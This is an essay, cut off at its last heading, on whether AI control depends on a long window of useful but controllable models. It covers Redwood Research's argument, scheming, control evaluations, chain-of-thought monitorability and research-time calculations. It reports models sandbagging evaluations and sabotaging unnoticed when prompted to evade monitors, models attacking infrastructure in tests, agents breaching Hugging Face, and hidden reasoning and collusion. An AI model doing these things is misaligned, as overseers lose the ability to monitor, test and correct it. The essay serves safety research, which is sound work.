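# Does AI control depend on a long period of useful but controllable models?

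## What is AI control, and what window does it assume?

AI control is an approach to safety that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe even if they are misaligned and try to subvert their safeguards. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers at the non-profit Redwood Research coined the term "AI control" in December 2023, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In January 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood made the general case for the approach in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*.

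Greenblatt and Shlegeris want developers to use the first models that can reduce the danger from later ones, mostly by having them do safety research very quickly. They do not claim that safeguards can contain any AI, however capable, so developers need enough time to get this work done between the arrival of those first useful models and the first model that safeguards cannot contain.

### Two lines of defence

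Greenblatt and Shlegeris are concerned about scheming, in which an AI hides misaligned goals and acts to gain power later. Months of good behavior are little evidence against it, because a patient schemer has a reason to pass every test and would look the same as a model with good intentions. A schemer might also sabotage the experiments meant to expose it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris knew of only one way to rule out scheming with confidence: showing that a model is too weak to do it. In January 2024, they judged that GPT-4, then a frontier model, was too weak.

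Developers can respond to stronger models with alignment or control. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, so that no scheming arises. (The 2024 essay uses the word more narrowly, for the absence of scheming.) Control, as Mark Xu defines it in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, means that you are still all right if the AIs are not aligned and might want to "mess with you", and that you can still use them for productive work, including more research on alignment and control. In *27*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Shlegeris told Filan (2024) that you may be safe either because the models don't try to cause problems or because they try as hard as they can and fail. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* makes the same distinction between an AI's motivations and the options open to it.

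A scheming model causes a catastrophe only if both defences fail, so the probabilities multiply. In Greenblatt and Shlegeris's example, a model has a 10 per cent chance of scheming, and safeguards reduce the chance that a scheming model causes a catastrophe to 10 per cent, so the total risk from scheming is 1 per cent. The calculation doesn't assume that the two defences fail independently, because the second figure is already conditional on scheming.

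AI control borrows its approach from corporate security. A company cannot be sure that none of its employees has taken a bribe or works for a rival, so a careful company designs its systems to withstand a few disloyal employees. Its security team lists the plausible attackers, including compromised contractors and staff, and works out what resources each would have. The team chooses core properties to protect, such as that the weights of a model (the numbers that make up a trained AI) never leave the company's servers. Then it argues that each attacker would probably fail to break those properties even with the best strategy available. Redwood Research proposes that AI companies add their own models to the list of attackers.

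The analogy to compromised employees works up to a point. Such employees are few and about as clever as the people watching them, but an AI company may run a huge number of copies of one model. Shlegeris told Filan that without special countermeasures, even AIs of roughly human ability would outnumber their overseers and could cause huge problems for them. The company also can't just lock the models up, because they will need fairly broad access to do a lot of work. Greenblatt disliked the older term "boxing" partly because it suggests a very powerful system with almost no freedom to act, whereas he was thinking of systems closer to human ability with broader access.

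Treating the model as an attacker lets developers assess what it can do rather than what it wants, and they have better tests for abilities than for motives. In a control evaluation, a red team (people who play the attacker) looks for the best ways a hostile model could defeat the planned safeguards, and the developer estimates how often these attacks would succeed. Catching the model before it does serious damage counts as a success, because Greenblatt and Shlegeris think a developer with clear evidence of scheming is far more likely to shut the model down. Even if an evaluation gave a less than 1 per cent chance of catastrophe from scheming models, they would estimate the real chance at roughly 5 to 20 per cent, since the evaluators may have missed something.

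Governments and companies have since taken up the idea. CSET says that President Trump's AI Action Plan recommends a federal technology programme to advance "AI control systems", along with interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models) and robustness against attack. It also counts Google DeepMind among the companies that describe control as a second line of defence. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the second annual conference on control, reports that by April 2026 OpenAI was monitoring the traffic of its internal coding agents, and a researcher from the evaluation organisation METR had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. OpenAI had found other misbehaviour but no scheming. Nearly all the keynote speakers agreed that most of the risk is still to come, so the safeguards already in use have not yet been tested on the models that the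 2024 argument is about.

### Three properties on a line

Greenblatt and Shlegeris define those models by three properties. A model is very dangerous if it could cause an existential catastrophe without countermeasures. It is transformatively useful if, fully deployed, it could substantially reduce the risk from later AI systems, probably by greatly speeding up research and some other tasks ("perhaps 30x"). It is uncontrollable if it is so good at evading safeguards or sabotaging their evaluations that control is infeasible.

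Put on a single line of rising capability, the properties mark out four stretches:

| Stretch of capability | Very dangerous | Transformatively useful | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early models | No | No | No |
| Danger before usefulness | Yes | No | No |
| The control window | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beyond the window | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shlegeris told Filan that models in the second stretch should be left switched off, because nothing they offer could justify the danger. That stretch may be short. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think the work they want from a transformatively useful model is about as hard as surviving and gaining influence as an independent agent, so the usefulness and the danger should arrive close together. Their argument instead depends on models becoming transformatively useful before they become uncontrollable. They expect this because reducing the risk from later AI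 probably doesn't take wildly superhuman skill.

"Uncontrollable" here describes a model's ability to defeat control, not whether it would try to, so an uncontrollable AI could be perfectly safe if it were aligned. Because the definition uses the word "infeasible", whether a model counts as controllable also depends on cost. Redwood Research roughly guessed that once AI assistance lets a company work twice as fast, keeping control would take something like 10 per cent of the company's resources, but admitted that this is hard to estimate before anyone has seriously tried. A company that refused to spend that much would find its models uncontrollable in practice at a lower level of capability than a company that did. The upper boundary therefore depends on the safeguards and the budget as well as on the model.

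The line is a simplification, because models are better at some things than at others. A model that was brilliant at hacking but mediocre at research might become uncontrollable without ever having been very useful.

### Width and length

The control window is the range of capability in which models are transformatively useful but still controllable. Its width is the difference in capability between the two ends of that range, and its length is the calendar time that the leading models spend within it. People often confuse width with length.

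*I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, a LessWrong post by Alec, starts the window at the weakest AI that could take over the world if nobody had done any control research, and ends it where control research stops being enough. This window therefore starts when AI becomes dangerous, whereas Redwood's starts when AI becomes useful, and it is by definition the range that control research adds. The post explicitly measures the window in capability. On a scale Alec made up, an AI with 200 "intelligence points" is the first that could take over, and a moderate effort at control raises that threshold to 225.

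Alec thinks this window is narrow. Some of his readers thought he had underestimated its width, and one objected to the lower boundary. This reader argued that long before an AI could take over, it might have lasting goals of its own and sabotage alignment research to pursue them. Safeguards that stopped it then would leave later models better aligned or less well placed to escape. On that view, control starts to matter somewhat before Alec's window opens. The disagreement is partly about what to call the window and partly about when control is useful, and it doesn't settle how many months the window would last.

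If the window is *W* points wide and the leading developers gain *v* points a month, it lasts *W*/*v* months. On Alec's made-up scale, developers gaining two points a month would cross a 25-point window in a little over a year. At ten points a month, they would cross it in two and a half months, with the same safeguards and the same models along the way. If a developer builds a model inside the window and then stops, the width stays the same but the window lasts as long as the developer can stay there.

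The pace also matters for research on safeguards. If better methods push the upper boundary out by five points, they add two and a half months in the slow case above and about two weeks in the fast case. Hearing that control techniques are improving therefore tells us about the window's width, but we need to know the pace to work out how much time the improvement adds.

Alec suggests measuring the benefit by the total alignment research done during the window, and this seems better than measuring it by calendar time. A short window with very productive models could yield more research than a long one in which the models do poor work or the company spends most of the time setting up its safeguards. But for any given rate of useful work, a longer window yields more research.

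### Where control gives out

Greenblatt and Shlegeris call control "a fundamentally limited approach" and expect it to fail eventually in two ways. At some level of capability, no practical set of safeguards will contain the model. At some level, developers will also no longer be able to tell reliably whether the safeguards work. The second failure is arguably worse, because a developer could leave the window without knowing it. CSET also warns that it may be hard to see when safeguards can no longer withstand the most advanced agents, in part because the people testing the safeguards have only human-level abilities.

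Both failures stem from a shortage of what Redwood Research calls trusted labour, meaning humans and the weaker models that nobody suspects of scheming. In most safeguards, trusted labour checks the work of a stronger, untrusted model. That can work while the capability gap between them is moderate. Greenblatt told Filan that the AIs must not be able to take actions that look fine to people, even after long and detailed review, but have consequences nobody could have predicted. Once a model can take such actions, the checkers are approving things they don't understand.

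The limit therefore depends on the gap between the strongest model and the best available overseers, so better overseers would move it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris rely heavily on GPT-4 being trustworthy, and say they would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were colluding against its developers. They also worry about models that reason at length, or pass messages to one another, in a form people can't read. They think control could cope with a good deal of this, but they name it as one of the main reasons even the earliest transformatively useful models might be uncontrollable.

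They see almost no hope that these methods can keep AI far beyond human ability safe. They haven't strictly ruled out a form of control that would work on arbitrarily powerful systems without any understanding of their internals, but they consider it "exceedingly unlikely to exist". A developer who wants to build such AI will have to rely on alignment, or on another method that doesn't need overseers to keep up with the AI. Critics don't dispute this limit, and *The Case Against AI Control Research* bases its objection on it.

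### How long the authors expected the window to last

The 2024 essay has a section on how long developers will have AI that is both controllable and transformatively useful. If companies develop capabilities as fast as possible, the authors think this window is reasonably likely to be too short (for example, six months or one year). But they find it plausible that developers could hold off building uncontrollable AI for at least several years, which they say "could suffice".

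The six months and the year are two researchers' considered judgements, offered as examples of what "too short" might look like, and don't come from a model or data set. The wording is cautious about both the problem and the remedy: the window is "reasonably likely" to be too short, it is "plausible" that delay is possible, and delay "could" suffice. Even so, the researchers said in the same essay that argued for control that the window might be too short if everyone simply pressed on. They hoped the leading developers would prevent this by deciding to wait while they were still some way ahead of their rivals.

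A fast takeoff or a large overhang could make the window shorter than its width suggests. Takeoff is the passage from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human experts. If it is fast, meaning it takes months or less, developers cross the window faster. An overhang is an unused stock of computing power, methods or latent model ability that can produce a sudden jump in capability once used. With a large enough overhang, developers might go straight from a model that is not yet transformatively useful to one that is already uncontrollable, with no model in between to put to work.

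People who work on control do plan for rapid progress. *ControlConf 2026* reports that several talks at the April 2026 conference used a shared timeline from the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and others. The timeline has an automated coder by mid-2028, a superintelligent AI researcher by early 2029 and artificial superintelligence by mid-2029. These are 25th-percentile dates, so they are earlier than the forecasters' median, and the gap between two of them isn't a proper forecast of the time between those events. Taken as a single scenario, though, the timeline leaves about a year between the automated coder and superintelligence. The control window would have to fit within that year, and it would presumably close before the end, since Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect control to fail well short of superintelligence.

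## Will models become useful before they become uncontrollable?

Greenblatt and Shlegeris of Redwood Research argue that models will become useful before they become uncontrollable. They first claim that a useful model will already be dangerous, so a developer can't avoid the problem by waiting for a brilliant but harmless research assistant. They then claim that a model can be useful and dangerous but still unable to defeat careful safeguards.

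### Why a useful model is already dangerous

The argument starts from a list of jobs that Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, thought an AI company might want to speed up with AI labour. Models could work on aligning stronger models, find and patch security holes, look for signs of misaligned AI elsewhere, help enforce agreements between developers, and advise on future dangers. To speed up this work drastically, a model would need broad knowledge and the ability to make complicated plans, write software, reason about research, communicate well and understand its own situation. An AI that had these abilities and wanted power could do enormous harm if nobody took precautions.

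The argument depends on how varied the list is. A program that only checks mathematical proofs might help safety research without endangering anyone. But a collection of such tools would probably speed up the work on the whole list by far less than the factor of 30 that Greenblatt and Shlegeris have in mind.

### The skills that would defeat control

They most fear skill that is "qualitatively wildly superhuman", meaning that even a human team with months to spare and good tools would be unable to do what the model does, or to understand how its output works. Beating a person who has the same amount of time isn't enough to qualify.

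A model could be far better than people at most skills, such as Go, without becoming harder to control. Greenblatt and Shlegeris name hacking, persuasion, and the manipulation of scientific results or conceptual arguments as the main domains where such an advantage would matter. A model that far ahead of people at hacking could give its overseers code they couldn't check. Control evaluations would also be less reliable, because a red team can't imitate an attacker whose methods it couldn't discover in months.

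There is an argument that the first transformatively useful models won't be wildly superhuman at everything, because a weaker model would already be useful enough and would come first. Developers can run a huge number of copies of a model at high speed, so one about as good as a top human scientist would probably be sufficient. The argument holds only if capability rises in steps small enough for somebody to build the weaker model.

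A model with lopsided abilities is harder to rule out. Suppose a developer trains a general model on so much protein data that it can propose a working protein in one step, with no explanation. The proteins test well, but nobody knows why they work or whether the model is scheming. Greenblatt and Shlegeris concede that control can't resolve this case unless the developer makes the model do the task in a more legible way. They would rather put the protein knowledge in a separate tool and have the general model use that tool as a human scientist does. They expect developers can avoid such cases, because the jobs on Karnofsky's list probably don't require superhuman ability in the dangerous domains.

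Security work looks like an awkward exception. Karnofsky's list includes finding holes in software, which is also much of the skill of hacking. A company that wants its models to protect the world's computers therefore has a good reason to train them in hacking, a domain where Greenblatt and Shlegeris would like to avoid training.

A model might also pick up a dangerous skill by accident. If the only training text available were chat logs of people trying to extort one another, a model would become expert at extortion while learning anything else. Real training data is much broader. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think that ability in dangerous domains roughly follows general ability, unless developers train far more heavily on those domains than on everything else. In January 2024, language models' strengths and weaknesses in programming, essay writing and research looked roughly like those of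 humans. Greenblatt and Shlegeris also gave a 30 to 40 per cent chance that early useful models would get a large part of their ability by imitating human thinking, which would keep their strengths and weaknesses close to ours.

They had heard two objections. The first was that models train on so much human conversation that they will be far better than people at persuasion by the time they are any good at science. They answered that evolution probably did more to make humans resistant to persuasion than to make them good at modern science, so persuasion should be harder for models than science. The second was that a programming model would know countless security flaws from reading the world's code. They weren't persuaded, and thought a developer could probably afford to write new software and keep most of its models from reading it, though hardware flaws would remain. They still called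 the question one of their main uncertainties about control, because they had few data points.

### The part that is hard to justify

Greenblatt and Shlegeris believe careful safeguards would control models that are merely very good at the dangerous skills, but admit that this is "harder for us to succinctly justify". Every control technique they have considered fails under some conditions. They are optimistic because they have thought through many cases and concluded that a model would find it very hard to get past all the techniques a careful company could practically use, even while the company got plenty of useful work out of it. Readers who haven't worked through the same cases have to take much of this on trust.

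They do offer an intuition based on the schemer's position. The schemer can't tell a real opportunity from a test. It may not know the date or what its overseers have learned since it last ran. It may have little time to think, while the people building the defences have as long as they need. Other copies of the same model may settle on different plans, and one bad mistake could expose the schemer for good.

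Greenblatt and Shlegeris compare an AI company's problem of controlling its models with the security problem at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that has to protect a fortune from thieves. Coinbase's attackers can spend months on each attempt and try a different approach if they fail, whereas a closely supervised model can do neither. Even so, Greenblatt and Shlegeris judge the AI company's problem to be harder overall. They expect control to work only for companies that make it a core priority, so their prediction that models will become useful before they become uncontrollable applies only to those companies.

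### Reasoning that people cannot read

Much of the schemer's weakness comes from being unable to reason at length in private. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, using one pass through the network for each piece. To solve a hard problem, it writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and builds on them. Greenblatt and Shlegeris guessed that a single pass through GPT-4 was worth perhaps a few seconds of human thinking. A model like that can't work out an elaborate plan without writing some of it down, where a monitor can read it.

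Greenblatt and Shlegeris's argument requires that a model can't use its writing to think about an unrelated topic much better than it could in a single pass, unless this is visible in the writing. This is a weaker condition than the writing being a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. They thought the models of early 2024 met the weaker condition.

If models could reason at length without writing, the red team would lose its biggest advantage, more time to think than the model has. Monitors would have less information. Developers would also find it harder to draw out and measure a model's full ability, because they couldn't supervise its intermediate steps. If models could send one another messages that people can't read, preventing them from colluding would be "virtually impossible".

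Greenblatt and Shlegeris think transformatively useful models might need to do the equivalent of several months of human thinking between readable outputs, but probably not much more. They think control could work when some tasks take about three months' worth of this private reasoning, but they don't expect it to work at 1,000 years' worth. The amount they think models might need is therefore already about as much as they are fairly comfortable with. They don't say where between three months and 1,000 years control would fail.

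### The case for a narrow window

Alec Harris, whose LessWrong post introduced the made-up scale of intelligence points, expects the window to close early as well as to be narrow. He considers 200 points, where his window opens, a high level of ability because taking over the world is difficult. The AI would have to escape the company, gain power and overcome human resistance, using methods it was never trained in. Control researchers therefore have to contain a very capable AI from the start, and once moderate safeguards have raised the ability needed for takeover to 225 points, any further improvement has to hold back an even stronger one. He also thinks that AIs will be fairly good at the particular tasks involved in defeating safeguards.

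Harris's 25 points illustrate his view but aren't evidence for it. They also don't measure the width of Redwood's window, which opens when models become useful. If transformatively useful work starts at 215 points, developers have a 10-point window. If it starts at 230, they have no window, even if control research achieves everything he supposes it can.

He is more hopeful about alignment than control because control researchers face an AI that is trying to make them fail, while alignment researchers work on problems with algorithms and data, which may be hard but involve no adversary. Smarter models may call for new algorithms or better data, but he expects the difficulty of alignment to grow more slowly than the models' raw ability.

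Harris considers the objection that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, is also a kind of opponent because it finds any gap between what developers reward and what they want. He thinks people overstate this. One of his readers disagreed and said he would rather fight the AI than gradient descent. The reader argued that alignment researchers optimise directly for the property they want, so training exploits every flaw in how they specify it. Researchers who look inside a model without training on what they find, he argued, contend only with the model's own efforts.

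The contrast also weakens once a model is scheming because, as Redwood's researchers point out, a schemer can sabotage alignment experiments too. Harris's argument is strongest for alignment work that succeeds before any scheming starts. His *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed* suggests that the period without scheming might end, because he expects training on long tasks to push models towards pursuing outcomes, and then towards seeking power.

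He concludes that the field should put about eight times as much effort into alignment as into control. He estimates that 20 to 25 per cent of technical safety researchers work on alignment and 5 to 6 per cent on control, a ratio of about four to one. With equal numbers in each field, he thinks control work would be about a quarter as valuable as alignment work. Each extra person matters more in the smaller field, but he guesses that control will run out of good ideas twice as fast, which halves that advantage. With *r* alignment researchers for each control researcher, extra control work is therefore *r*/2 times as valuable as it would be with equal numbers. Extra work in either field is equally valuable when *r* is 8. At today's ratio of about 4, extra control work is about half as valuable as extra alignment work.

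All of these inputs are rough guesses, and other people guess differently. One reader agreed that alignment should get more people than control, but put the ratio at three or four to one. He added that AI companies already want to do much of this alignment work for their own reasons, so outsiders achieve less by adding to it. Harris, who had been counting the companies' own safety staff, replied that if those staff were split sixteen to one, he would want outsiders to aim for roughly four or five to one, which is near the reader's figure. Mark Xu, in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, guesses that the best split among his readers is close to even.

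The reader who proposed three or four to one also thought the window was wider than Harris allowed. He argued that developers can deny a model the space to think in secret, and that they can block suspicious actions and examine them closely. Harris suspects that a schemer's strategies may look nothing like the ones a red team tries. Another reader answered that developers can run their control experiments when it matters, on the actual model in its actual setting. These replies are fairly convincing as long as people can still read models' reasoning and models aren't too far ahead at hacking, but both conditions became harder to meet in 2026.

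### Hacking skill in 2026

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its own Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at this level in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026. It had first treated a model as High, the level below, only that February, and had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

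In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In another test, it found and used two unknown flaws that weren't part of the exercise. So the 2024 hope that good programming models wouldn't also be good at finding security flaws now looks doubtful, however Astra acquired the skill.

Astra's results still fall short of what Greenblatt and Shlegeris meant by wildly superhuman. Expert human teams also break into browsers and operating systems, and people could evidently understand the two unexpected flaws, because OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers. A model that was wildly superhuman at hacking in the 2024 sense would use methods that an expert team couldn't find or understand in months, and OpenAI reported nothing like that. But Greenblatt and Shlegeris don't treat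 every model below that level as safe. They say that whether control works depends heavily on exactly how superhuman a model is.

OpenAI also reported that Astra behaves better than Sol. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later built a test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure when its assigned task was too hard. Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good news about alignment but weak evidence of where the control window ends, since a scheming model that was waiting for a better opportunity would also have passed.

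Astra is no longer the newest model. Zvi, in his newsletter *AI #197*, calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. He also reports that US government agencies have issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and that several large technology companies want a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. He was still waiting for the facts to become clear, so it is too early to treat this news as a measure of any model's hacking skill.

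### Written reasoning in 2026

Readable reasoning seemed fairly secure at the start of the year. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little ability in tests to control what they wrote while thinking. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't control what it writes will struggle to hide its plans.

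Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on September 3, reported more worrying results. Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out certain kinds of sabotage unnoticed. The underperformance is especially relevant here because Redwood's definition of an uncontrollable model includes the ability to spoil the tests of its own safeguards.

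These were mostly tests in which people had told Astra to avoid the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A big takeover plan would presumably need a lot of it. Across about 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

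Later work suggests that Astra is part of a trend. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two proxies for how easily people can monitor a model: how much it can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning, and some changes to their architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over what it writes, as can training on text that other models produced. The researchers call both proxies imperfect, but based on the two together, they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

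Inc. Russia reports that in some of the same study's tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. A model's ability to edit its reasoning is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the model intends to deceive anyone.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar trend in its own testing of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". This finding is more credible because the institute doesn't build the models. The institute had already expected some decline, warning in May that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without intervention.

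This is the condition that worried Greenblatt and Shlegeris, and it is getting worse. But nobody has converted these results into equivalent human thinking time, so we can't say whether Astra's private reasoning is closer to a minute's worth or a month's. A new architecture could quickly change that amount. Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* describes a dispute over "recurrent depth", a design in which a model processes a question several times internally without writing out each round. Three former OpenAI researchers are calling for more work to preserve people's ability to monitor chains of thought, and OpenAI says it supports such work too.

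A company could delay some of the loss of readability in its models by paying for more computing power. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to reach the same answer.

### Is hacking outrunning research?

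There will be a period of useful but controllable models only if models become good enough at research to be transformatively useful before they become good enough at hacking, or at another dangerous skill, to defeat the safeguards. A single scale of intelligence can't show which will happen first, because it assumes that every skill improves together. If developers improve hacking faster than research, models will be better at hacking by the time they become useful, and the period will be shorter.

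At first glance, models appear more autonomous at hacking than at AI research. OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic, describing its own research in September, said that Claude was "not operating fully autonomously for any measured subset of AI R&D work", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. On Anthropic's scale, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a fully autonomous AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

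Such a gap could plausibly arise because attacks on computers are much easier to score than safety research. An attack either works or it doesn't, so a developer can train a model on thousands of attempts and score each one automatically.

But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two models come from different companies and are rated on scales that measure different things. Anthropic's scale also sets a higher bar than the control plan requires, since a model could greatly speed up safety research while people still chose the problems and checked the results. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

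Models' research skills are improving quickly too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. But reproducing a paper is much easier than having a good idea for one, so this progress shows that models have a necessary skill, not that they are close to transformative usefulness.

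Astra's Critical rating for hacking doesn't show that the model is uncontrollable, because the rating doesn't test whether safeguards can contain it. Companies still monitor their models on a large scale. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that a monitor checked every action before they took it. The monitor blocked about one in every 47,000 of their decisions. These figures show that constant monitoring is practical for today's models, but not how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

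To find out whether models will become useful before they become uncontrollable, researchers would need to test how much a model contributes to safety research and whether the same model can defeat a serious set of safeguards, then repeat both tests as models improve. Better data on research automation would help with the first test. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates. The benchmarks may also miss whether automation speeds up safety work as much as capabilities work, and whether oversight can keep pace. The 2026 evidence gives good reason to think the period of useful but controllable models is shrinking as models get better at defeating safeguards, but it provides no way to measure how much of that period is left.

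## How much time would the plan need?

The 2024 essay from Redwood Research contains one short calculation of how long the plan would take. It assumes that a company needs three months to set up its safeguards and other safety measures, that the remaining research would take the whole company 30 years without AI, and that a transformatively useful model speeds up research by a factor of 30. The research would then take one year, and the whole plan a year and three months.

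If *S* is the set-up time, *R* is the research required (in years at the unaided pace) and *k* is the speed-up, then the time needed is

*T* = *S* + *R*/*k*

The 30 years are consecutive years of the company working at full strength, not the combined hours of its staff. The goal is also ambitious, because it requires enough research to make everything people had done before obsolete.

Fifteen months is longer than the six months or one year that the same essay gives as examples of too short a window. By the same formula, a company would need a 40x speed-up to finish in one year, or 120x to finish in six months. If it had completed its set-up before the window opened, it would need 30x for one year or 60x for six months.

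### Why stronger models soon stop saving time

Redwood Research uses the calculation to argue that a company in a hurry would gain less than it seems by building a faster model. With a 3,000x speed-up, the 30 years of research would take under four days, but the set-up would still take three months. The whole project would therefore go less than five times faster, even though the model does research a hundred times faster than before.

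Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes this pattern. Speeding up one part of a job can never bring the total time below the time the other parts take. The 30x and 3,000x rows below are Redwood's examples, and the others follow from the formula.

| Speed-up | Time for 30 years of research | Total with set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3 years | 3 years 3 months |
| 30x | 1 year | 1 year 3 months |
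| 100x | 3.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 300x | 1.2 months | 4.2 months |
| 3,000x | Under 4 days | Just over 3 months |

Going from 10x to 30x saves two years, but going from 300x to 3,000x saves only about a month, and the company would have to build a much more dangerous model to get it.

The argument is weaker if there is much more research to do. Suppose the work would take 300 years unaided. It would then take ten years with a 30x model and about five weeks with a 3,000x model, so a company would be under far more pressure to build the stronger model regardless of the risk.

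*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* gives another reason to expect little from stronger models. It summarises a rough plan by Ryan Greenblatt and a co-author for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. Greenblatt and his co-author expect human understanding to become the bottleneck once models can automate both AI research and safety work. The company would have to hold a smarter model back until people understood its research well enough to be sure it was correct. In the formula, *k* would stop rising even though the models kept improving.

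The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about human review. He points out that people could evaluate the work as the models produce it and intervene only when they find a problem, instead of approving each step before the next one starts. This seems reasonable for honest mistakes. It is riskier with a schemer, which might do its damage before anybody intervenes, and Carlsmith says that possible schemers call for stricter evaluation. Scientists have a good record of judging one another's work, but they have rarely had to judge people who were trying to sabotage the field.

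### How much research fits in a given window?

Redwood's formula calculates the time needed for a given amount of research. Developers may not get to choose how long the window lasts, so it is also useful to calculate how much research they could do in a given time. In a window of *W* years, the research done is *k* × (*W* − *S*). The figures below are new calculations based on Redwood's assumptions, with a 30x speed-up throughout.

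| Length of window | Research done if set-up takes the first 3 months | Research done if set-up is already finished |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 1 year | 22.5 years | 30 years |
| 3 years | 82.5 years | 90 years |

Finishing the set-up early adds 7.5 years of research in every row, which matters proportionally more when the window is short. It doubles the total in the six-month window but adds only about 9 per cent in the three-year window. If 30 years of research is really all the company needs, it would finish well within a three-year window with or without early preparation.

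These figures assume a constant 30x speed-up. A company that kept improving its models would get more from the later months. Suppose the speed-up rises steadily from 10x to 50x over six months. The average is still 30x, but the first three months yield 5 years of research and the last three yield 10. Spending the first three months on set-up would then lose a third of the total rather than half. But the most productive months are also the closest to the point where control fails, so the company would rely most on its models when its safeguards were under the most strain.

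Some of the preparation can happen years ahead. In Greenblatt and his co-author's plan, a preparation phase has already begun and lasts until AI makes research labour about three times as productive. Redwood Research thought in 2024 that a company could cheaply practise on GPT-4 by treating it as if it could scheme. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends writing detailed research proposals now and building research software that new models can plug into. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* argues more broadly that how much work AIs could safely do depends on how well prepared the cautious developers are, so those developers would want to do a lot of alignment research in advance.

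A company can't prepare everything, though, because at least some of the control testing has to wait until the model exists. So a well-prepared company could approach the limit in the right-hand column of the table but probably not reach it.

### When speed itself does harm

So far we have assumed that the window has a fixed length. But a model that speeds up safety research can probably speed up capabilities research too, which would shorten the window while the company is using it.

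Suppose the window spans two years of progress at today's rate, and AI makes both capabilities and safety research ten times faster. The leading developers would then cross the window in 2.4 months. In that time, a company could do as much safety research as it would have done in two years without the speedup.

If the plan also needs three months of set-up that AI can't accelerate, the set-up takes longer than the window lasts, and the company gets no safety research done. With no acceleration, the same set-up would have left 21 months for research. At 5x, the window lasts 4.8 months, and the 1.8 months left after set-up yield nine months' worth of research. At 8x, the window lasts three months, and the set-up takes all of it.

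If the window spans *P* years of progress at today's rate, set-up takes *S* calendar years, and capabilities and safety research both accelerate by a factor of *k*, there is time for *P* − *kS* years' worth of safety research, or none if *kS* exceeds *P*. Each month of work at human speed means *k* fewer months' worth of safety research. The harm therefore comes from whatever doesn't accelerate, such as set-up and human review. An experiment that has to run for a month still takes a month. If research is 10 times faster, a government that needs six months to agree on a rule will see five years' worth of progress before it decides.

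In Redwood's example, Amdahl's law means that a faster model eventually stops helping much, but it never makes the project take longer. If capabilities accelerate as well, a faster model can cause a plan that would have worked to fail before it starts. Redwood's example therefore depends on the company being able to keep using its 30x model for a year without anyone else forcing it to move faster.

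Bottlenecks can also slow capabilities research, which would help the plan. Improving how developers first train a large model takes a lot of computing power, and extra AI researchers can't supply more chips. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum forecast added that testing gets slower as models improve. If a model can do tasks that take a week, the obvious way to measure its progress is to give it week-long tasks. Capabilities researchers would have to wait for the results or find a quicker substitute, while the reader expected that much alignment research could still use tasks lasting minutes or hours. If he is right, AI could speed up alignment research more than capabilities research.

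### How good are the inputs?

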